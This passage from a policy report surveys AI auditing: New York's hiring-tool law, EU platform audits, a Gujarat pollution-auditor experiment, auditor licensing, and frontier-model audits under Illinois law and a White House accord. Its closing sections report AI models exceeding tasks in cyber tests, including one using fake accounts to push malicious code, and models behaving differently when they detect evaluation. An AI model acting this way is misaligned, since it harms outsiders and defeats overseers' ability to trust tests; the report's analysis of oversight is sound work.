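It is less clear that any of this has extended to Local Law 144. In *Remarks as Prepared*, an April 2026 speech, Levine (2026) described millions of dollars recovered for delivery workers, fast-food staff and restaurants. Those cases enforced minimum pay, predictable schedules and caps on fees, and none concerned hiring software.

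### Europe's yearly platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act gives companies much less say over whether it applies to them. The European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and named the first 19 in April 2023. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check how the company handles reports of illegal content, whether it explains the recommender systems that choose what users see, and whether it has assessed and reduced risks such as election manipulation and harm to children. The company must give auditors access to relevant data and premises, and answer their questions.

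The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty:

- **Positive** means that the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments** means that it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about how the platform measures compliance.
- **Negative** means that it did not comply.

The auditor uses these conclusions to reach an overall opinion, which is expressed in the same three terms. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty gets the same overall result as one that fails ten. The individual conclusions are therefore much more informative. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific changes and a timetable. The platform then has a month to set out what it will do, and must justify rejecting any recommendation. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months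 of receiving the audit, but can remove confidential information.

Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the early work. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, a specialist company, audited Wikipedia. It had also worked under the New York law, where its audit for the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios by race.

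The first reports came out in late November 2024. Auditors generally passed platforms on most of their duties and failed them on some. These audits are more critical than the New York ones, where auditors don't have to say whether a tool is acceptable. A second round followed in November 2025, and a third was due a year later. Because the audits recur and use a common template, readers can check whether a platform has fixed a fault it promised to fix.

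Platforms still have some influence over what auditors examine. Since July 2025, the audits have also covered the promises platforms make under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, but platforms choose whether to sign it. X left an earlier version of the code in 2023, so its auditor has no such promises to check.

Platforms also influence the standard they are audited against. The Digital Services Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks but does not specify how much is enough. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can criticise a weak benchmark, but the company chooses it first, much as providers under the AI Act decide what level of risk is acceptable.

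Researchers had worried about this kind of audit before the first reports appeared. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned that the standard routines and tight timetables of traditional audit firms could crowd out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms. Daphne Keller (2024), an American expert on platform law, argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* that audits encourage platforms to turn difficult judgements about speech into standard procedures easy to count and check. Power made a similar argument about hospitals and universities. A platform could pass an audit of its complaints process by answering every complaint on time, even if many answers are wrong.

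### Did the audits lead to enforcement?

The Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million. It found that X misled users with its paid blue check marks, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to data. The audits cannot have prompted this case, because the Commission opened it in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audits were due. When it opened the case, the Commission cited X's risk assessment, transparency report and answers to its questions.

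An audit could still help the Commission later, for example by showing that a company knew about a fault and didn't fix it. After the Commission finds that a platform has broken one of the Act's special duties for the largest services, the platform must draw up a plan to correct the violation, including an independent audit of whether it has done so. Auditors may prove more useful for this than for finding violations, because the Commission has already decided what was wrong.

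### The two laws compared

| | New York's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides who is covered** | In practice, the employer | The European Commission |
| **What auditors check** | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Most of the platform's duties under the Act |
| **Can a company fail?** | No, there is no pass mark | Yes, on each duty |
| **What the public sees** | A summary on the employer's website | The report and the platform's response, minus confidential parts |
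| **What the regulator can do** | Fine employers; it has relied mainly on complaints | Demand documents, inspect premises, order access to data and algorithms, and impose fines |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The most important difference, shown in the first row, is that everyone knows which European platforms must be audited, so a missing report would be obvious and the Commission could act on it at once. New York would have trouble copying this directly, since it has many thousands of employers and how they use a tool matters as much as which tool they buy. The European audits also support a regulator with plenty of other ways to get information, whereas New York's law consists almost entirely of the audit and the notice.

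### Is a weak law better than none?

Supporters of Local Law 144 can reasonably say that it was the first of its kind and that it produced data. Employers rarely published figures on bias in their hiring tools before 2023. Researchers can now reuse an open dataset with the results of 116 audits, and the Comptroller's criticism drew partly on the published audits. The law also created work for auditors, and at least one employer told the Cornell team that it had chosen not to use such hiring tools for its New York jobs.

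The data are much more useful for studying how auditors handle missing information and how employers present results than for studying discrimination. Researchers can't use them to determine how biased New York's hiring tools are, because employers with bad results have good reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination in hiring. An applicant who reads only the published ratios might trust these tools more than the evidence justifies.

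Connecticut's 2026 law on hiring tools borrows from New York's but does not require an audit, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). From October 2027, employers there will only have to tell applicants about the tool and the data it uses. Courts may consider any testing for bias when they hear a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test that New York's law does not provide.

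Levine is sceptical of disclosure in general. In the April speech, which was about prices and wages, he argued that people cannot protect themselves by reading more information and that clear limits on companies work better. One of his examples was the American railway law of 1887, which required railways to publish their rates. But that law also required the rates to be "reasonable and just", so publication helped people see whether a railway was breaking a rule. No such rule applies to the impact ratios published in New York.

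A pass mark would be difficult to set because the four-fifths rule is unreliable in small samples, and employers could still avoid it by declaring themselves exempt. A more modest change would require employers to file every audit with the city, and to file a short signed explanation whenever they use scoring software but believe the law does not cover it. City staff could then pick some of these explanations at random and ask to see how recruiters actually use the scores.

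## Who is fit to audit, and who should pay?

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. In New York an employer hires the auditor who checks its hiring software, and in Europe a platform hires the firm that examines its compliance with the Digital Services Act. An auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient one. AI auditing also has few agreed standards or qualifications, so outsiders struggle to judge whether an auditor is careful.

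For a 2022 study of the young field of algorithmic auditing, Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people and 189 organisations that did such audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 of the people, and interviewed ten industry leaders. They found no widely used standards, which made it hard to verify a company's claim that someone had audited its product. Their recommendations included a formal way of evaluating auditors, possibly including accreditation.

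*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, who broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs and who should issue credentials. In July 2026, after Illinois had ordered yearly audits of large AI developers, a column reprinted in CPA Practice Advisor as *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) complained that the law describes "a profession that does not exist".

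### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hire themselves. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They randomly assigned 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, putting 233 under new rules and leaving 240 under the old ones.

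The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace the auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

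Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new rules made a false report about 80% less likely. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, made most of the reductions.

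Low prices help to explain what had gone wrong. Plants under the old rules paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the readings, and an honest auditor could hardly compete at the lower price. This supports a working auditor's argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

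Gujarat also had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The state certified its auditors and reviewed them every two years, team members needed relevant degrees, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. These safeguards had not stopped the false reports. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully for the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the incentives mattered more than the choice of auditor.

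The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, though Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the study doesn't show whether companies would accept a compulsory fee.

### How much of this applies to AI

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, but their findings are harder to check than a pollution reading, which a second person can measure. Some AI audits are nearly as easy to check. New York could pick one bias audit in five at random and have another auditor recalculate the impact ratios from the employer's records. The two auditors might still get different ratios unless the city told them how to treat applicants who had not stated their sex. If auditors reported more truthfully, that would probably also change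 less in New York than in Gujarat, where the regulator could fine or close a plant that exceeded the pollution limit, because New York's law sets no limit for impact ratios.

Many other AI criteria have no true value to check against. A draft federal bill, for example, would have auditors judge whether a powerful model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Even narrower tests are hard to design. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Two honest experts could reach opposite conclusions. If a regulator paid them according to how closely they agreed, each would have a reason to guess the other's answer instead of giving their own.

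Planting faults for auditors to find could partly replace repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever employs the inspectors secretly changes something and sees whether they report it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried a version of this with AI in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Such a test measures auditors' skill, but to measure their honesty as well, a regulator would have to hide planted faults among ordinary paid audits, which would need the developer's help.

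Random assignment and central payment are easier to transfer to AI audits, because they remove the reward for pleasing a client even when there is no true value against which to check the auditor's accuracy. But Gujarat's auditors were largely interchangeable, since they all measured the same pollutants by the same procedures. Someone who audits hiring software well may know nothing about whether a model could help to make a biological weapon. A regulator would therefore have to assign auditors within each specialism, and some specialisms may have only a handful.

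### Ties other than fees

An auditor who takes no fee can still depend on the company being audited. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, has written AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes gaps in these conditions. The employment check misses people who recently left the company, used to consult for it or are waiting for a job offer from it. An evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also soften a report for fear that the company will not invite it back to test the next model.

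These gaps do not show that any particular evaluation was biased, and Bak-Coleman's most vivid example, about siblings who start a company and then evaluate it, is hypothetical. The worry about future access is the most serious because a central fund would not remove it. A legal right of access would remove it, because a company could no longer choose its evaluators by deciding whom to let in. Waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs at companies they have tested would address some of the other concerns, but would also make it harder to recruit people who know how these models work.

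### Audits that pass and still miss the point

An honest auditor also needs a standard that requires the right tests. American forensic laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what the tests should cover. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard with five public test reports from four laboratories. The laboratories were responsible for checking their own tools, so these were first-party audits, and the study is more about the quality of the standard than the independence of the auditor.

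On a permissive reading, all five audits satisfied the standard. Three of them predate it and only one claims to follow it, so the study shows what the standard would accept, not how laboratories responded to it. The audits left out some important questions:

- An analyst must first estimate how many people contributed to a sample. Two of the audits gave the software the true number instead. In another, analysts had guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed some real matches.
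- One laboratory said that a trained analyst would notice odd results and correct them, but did not test whether analysts do.
- The standard's drafters wanted laboratories to set limits on the kinds of sample the software could handle. None of the audits did so on the basis of the failures they had observed.

Jin and colleagues attribute the standard's weakness to undefined terms and to instructions to "consider" or "address" an issue, which a laboratory can follow with little or no testing. Two of them often testify as expert witnesses in DNA cases, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the reports they quote. The weakness matters in court because at least one judge has counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results.

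A standard for hiring tools could fail in the same way. If it told auditors to "consider" how recruiters use the scores, they could comply by writing one sentence in the report. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify the minimum tests and who must carry them out, and that people other than the intended users help write the standards. Defence lawyers, for instance, would have a strong reason to ask what happens when the analyst guesses wrong.

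### Registers and licences

Governments have started with the question of who may audit. On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. Only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on the laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards for independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that would check AI developers. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license such organisations,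 and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

The most detailed plan is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by two members of Congress (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license verification organisations. Applicants would have to disclose their funding, show that they are independent of the AI industry, and submit their testing methods for approval. The largest developers would need audits every six months and would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The auditor would have to report any important limit on what it was allowed to examine.

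Two parts of the draft resemble the Gujarat experiment. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risks, which would give it a reason to be strict. The Center could also order an extra audit to reproduce earlier findings. But the draft doesn't make these repeat audits random or routine, and developers would still hire their own auditors, which is closer to Gujarat's old system of certified auditors than to the one that worked.

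ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, including what their auditors must know. It builds on general rules for certifiers of management systems, which list payment by the client as a threat to impartiality. Those rules include safeguards meant to limit the threat, such as a ban on certifiers selling advice on the systems they certify, but the client still pays.

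Only one of these plans would take the choice of auditor away from the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and collect fees from companies that opt in. This is close to the Gujarat design, except that joining would be voluntary. Companies that expected a bad result could stay out, so the scheme would work much better if a law or a large customer required them to join.

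| Plan | Status in early December 2026 | Who could audit | Who would choose the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, AB 1405** | Signed | Auditors on the state register | Usually the company |
| **California, SB 813** | Signed; standards still to come | Depends on the standards | Not settled |
| **Virginia, HB 797** | Enacted as a study | Depends on later legislation | Not settled |
| **Federal draft** | Discussion draft | Organisations with a federal licence | The developer |
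| **ISO/IEC 42006** | Published; voluntary | Certifiers that meet the standard | The organisation seeking a certificate |
| **Federal clearinghouse** | Proposal | Accredited auditors | The clearinghouse |

### What a qualified auditor still needs

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most serious sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A register alone cannot prevent these failures. A good system also has to direct auditors to the main risks and the people affected, and stop companies from using a favourable report as a shield.

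An earlier report, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025), adds that impartial auditors need freedom to decide what to examine and how to describe what they find. Many private contracts might not give them that freedom. A company can hire a qualified auditor, limit the work to one low-risk feature, and advertise the result as an audit of the whole product.

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments but does not define who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who can be an assessor, but the criticism is fair, because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

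### Who might be shut out

Licensing tends to favour firms that can afford the application and paperwork. Big accounting firms already audit online platforms in Europe, and AICPA, the American accountants' institute, now jointly offers a combination of its established security examinations and technical tests of AI agents. Small specialist firms and university groups may understand the models better but have no compliance department.

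Large firms have the advantages that they can survive the loss of a client and have a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. But concern for its reputation had not stopped Andersen from approving them. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a body to oversee auditors and limiting what else they could sell to their clients. It did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the US financial regulator had argued for such a rule.

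Journalists and academics who test a system without the company's permission have no client, so they would have little reason to register. If California interpreted "AI audit" broadly, a company could argue that an unregistered researcher had broken the law by publishing unwelcome results. The federal draft avoids this problem because it requires a licence only for organisations that carry out the compulsory audits. California could do the same by applying its ban only to paid audits and to audits that satisfy a legal duty.

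Licensing auditors also gives power to whoever can withdraw their licences. The Federation of American Scientists warns of growing partisan influence on federal agencies, and an agency under political pressure could threaten to withdraw the licence of an auditor that criticised a favoured company. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and giving auditors a right of appeal would make this harder.

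Big firms could dominate auditing, but licensing can be designed to reduce that risk. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, which would let a small team qualify for the one kind of audit it does well. Assigning auditors centrally would also help, because small firms could get work without a sales department or a friendly relationship with an AI company. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned plants to each participating firm in proportion to its number of certified teams, and more firms wanted to take part than the researchers needed.

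## Can outsiders audit the developers of the most powerful models?

Even a well-qualified auditor can judge only what a company lets it examine. This is a particular problem with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Illinois will require the largest to hire outside auditors from 2028, and in September 2026 six technology companies promised the White House they would do so voluntarily.

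### Why these companies are a special case

A frontier model can do damage before its release, unlike hiring software, which harms nobody until an employer uses it. Developers test unfinished models and use them for their own work, sometimes with wider permissions than the public version has. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while still in testing, so an audit timed for their launch would have come too late to prevent the attack.

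Much of the evidence is also secret, often for good reason. Details of a company's security would help thieves, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two frontier developers have already had research stolen. But outsiders who see only public information cannot tell how a company ran a safety test or whether it left out bad results.

Frontier systems change too quickly for yearly audits to keep up. A developer can make the same model riskier by relaxing a filter or connecting the model to a new tool, so an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the system's day-to-day behavior.

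They also argue that auditors should examine the whole company. An auditor could truthfully report that the main chatbot is well controlled but miss a riskier version that only employees use. A company could also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could bypass every safeguard the auditor had approved.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims" and the evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep but secure access to non-public information. The proposal covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify.

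| Level | Duration | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: limited** | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information about that system | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| **2: moderate** | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings; safety documents, incident records and samples of logs; interviews across the company | Problems in anything they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
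| **3: high** | Several years | Full access to every model, and to all relevant staff and records; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| **4: very high** | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

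A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. On most other matters the auditor would take the company's word. At level 2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the model on sale is the one they examined, and find out whether managers followed the release procedure. At level 3 they would also search records of computing power for large training runs the company had not disclosed. At level 4 they would assume that the company is trying hard to cheat. This level borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

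In January 2026 the best outside assessments reached level 1. The paper recommended level 1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It estimated that level 2 would be practical by mid-2026, and that levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Nearly 50 people contributed to the proposal, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models and could gain from more demand for audits. The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the paper acknowledges. But its distinction between carelessness and fraud is useful. Auditors at levels 1 and 2 can catch a company that neglects its own rules, but would probably miss one that deliberately deceived them. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment.

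Access to records and a shortage of suitable auditors are probably bigger obstacles to outside audits than money. Even several million dollars a year is little to a company that spends billions on computing, but the company may be much less willing to open all its records. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand.

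### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The law, SB 315, passed the state's Senate 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which state laws of this kind define by the computing power they use in training and their revenue.

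Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from its own internal use of its models. From 1 January 2028 it must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with this part of the law. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes what the auditor's report must contain:

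- an account of whether the developer complied;
- recommendations for improving its policies and procedures;
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them the power to act.

The developer must give the auditor all the necessary material. But the developer writes the framework and so writes much of the standard it is audited against, as platforms do under the EU's Digital Services Act. A company with a vague framework could pass easily. Illinois limits this problem by listing subjects that the framework must cover, but it does not define how much risk is acceptable.

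The law also covers only very large disasters. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that current state bills set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The harm from a chatbot that encouraged a few users to hurt themselves would fall far below that threshold. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine that kind of harm too.

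The developer can redact the audit report before anyone in government reads it, removing whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and publishes a redacted copy and a summary on its website. The published copy must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. DLA Piper points out that no provision gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted report.

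The law's most serious weakness is that the regulator sees only the redacted report. The public does not need to read the details of a company's security, but the regulator cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators might be able to get it through a court. It would be simpler to send the full report to the state in confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that regulators receive unredacted reports in some cases.

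The law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations, and individuals cannot sue under it. For companies of this size, these penalties are small compared with the turnover-based fines in the Digital Services Act.

### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, follow them, and report serious safety incidents. Neither law requires an audit, only that developers disclose whether they used outside assessors. Legislators in both states considered making outside assessment mandatory but dropped the requirement, in New York after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Disclosure gives companies some reason to hire an assessor, since admitting that they did not may look bad,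 but the laws set no minimum standard for the assessment.

The EU AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but does not itself require an outside evaluator. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for serious risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is understandable because there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

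Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it obeys the Act. The code also concerns tests of a model, which are narrower than an audit of the company. Europe's advantage is that its regulator, the AI Office, doesn't have to rely on what a company's evaluator reports. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand access to a model, appoint its own experts to evaluate it, and seek fines.

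### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed a one-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that it calls for:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should also stop it from hacking other systems.
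2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this work and receives the auditors' reports.

The fourth layer lets the auditor report to someone who can, at least on paper, overrule the managers. The accord also applies during training, so it covers the kind of testing in which OpenAI's models broke out.

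Supporters prefer cooperation to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A voluntary agreement can also start sooner than a law. The signatories have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

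Critics reply that a company can break the promise without penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu says it formalises self-regulation in response to an alarming run of safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". The accord states that laws may eventually make sense.

The accord does not define independence either. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. Another firm might agree to examine only a few minor risks, and customers could mistake its favourable report for approval of the whole system. The accord would not clearly rule out either arrangement.

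On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed that by the end of the month each company must have an internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. By then the companies "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. As of early December, none of the six companies appears to have published an audit under the accord.

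| | Illinois SB 315 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Binding | Binding | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the AI Act | Voluntary |
| **Outside check** | Yearly audit of compliance with the framework rules | None; the company says whether it had one | Tests of a model, with exceptions | An audit or evaluation of safety controls |
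| **Who gets the results** | The state and the public, after redaction | Nobody, unless the company chooses | The AI Office | The board committee |
| **Start** | January 2028 | No audit duty | August 2025 | Auditors due by the end of 2026 |

### What outsiders have seen so far

Outside assessors already do some of this work, though their access varies widely. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers state that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review was fairly light. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after the company commented, but kept their conclusions.

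Reviewers who see only a company's report can judge its reasoning, but they cannot check whether the company ran its tests as described. Such a review would not meet even level 1 of the assurance scale, because level 1 includes running tests on the model. Jurkovic and colleagues deserve credit for stating these limits at the top of the page. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced better access for evaluators.

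The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had far more direct access to Claude Mythos 5, and its tests produced much more alarming results. AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

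Auditors could not have found this behaviour by reading Anthropic's documents unless the company had already seen it. But the tests themselves harmed outsiders. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Any private firm that Illinois developers hire for similar tests will need the same precautions.

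The US government also tests models before release, under voluntary agreements between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. These tests focus on what models can do and what that means for national security.

Amodei has proposed going further and placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact private or security-sensitive details, but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. This would be much better than reviewing a report. Chiodo agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none, but fears that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise them. The law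 professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the plan was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expects disputes over redaction to be political and commercial. Rotating the evaluators would reduce the risk of capture, and letting someone outside the company settle disputes over redaction would reduce the influence of politics and commercial interests on them.

### When the model suspects a test

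Even with better access, auditors may get misleading results, because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) notes that models' awareness of being tested has grown as they have become more capable.

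Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no misconduct. If the tests fairly represent real use, this is strong evidence that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. But if the model detected signs of a test in 900 runs, and the auditor trusts only the other 100, the results rule out only rates above about 3%. That is the most pessimistic reading, because a model can detect signs of a test and still behave as it would in real use.

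Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge rated whether awareness of a test had shaped something the model did. The judge rated 43% of transcripts this way for Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. These figures come from Anthropic's own report on the model, and cheema objects that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed. A model might behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real, and an auditor would need to know which.

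This uncertainty already affects how people interpret the AISI incident. According to XenoSpectrum, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference. Models may also respond to the identity of the tester. In August 2026 the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The answers differed little on average, but models tended to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models, some of them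 faster than expected.

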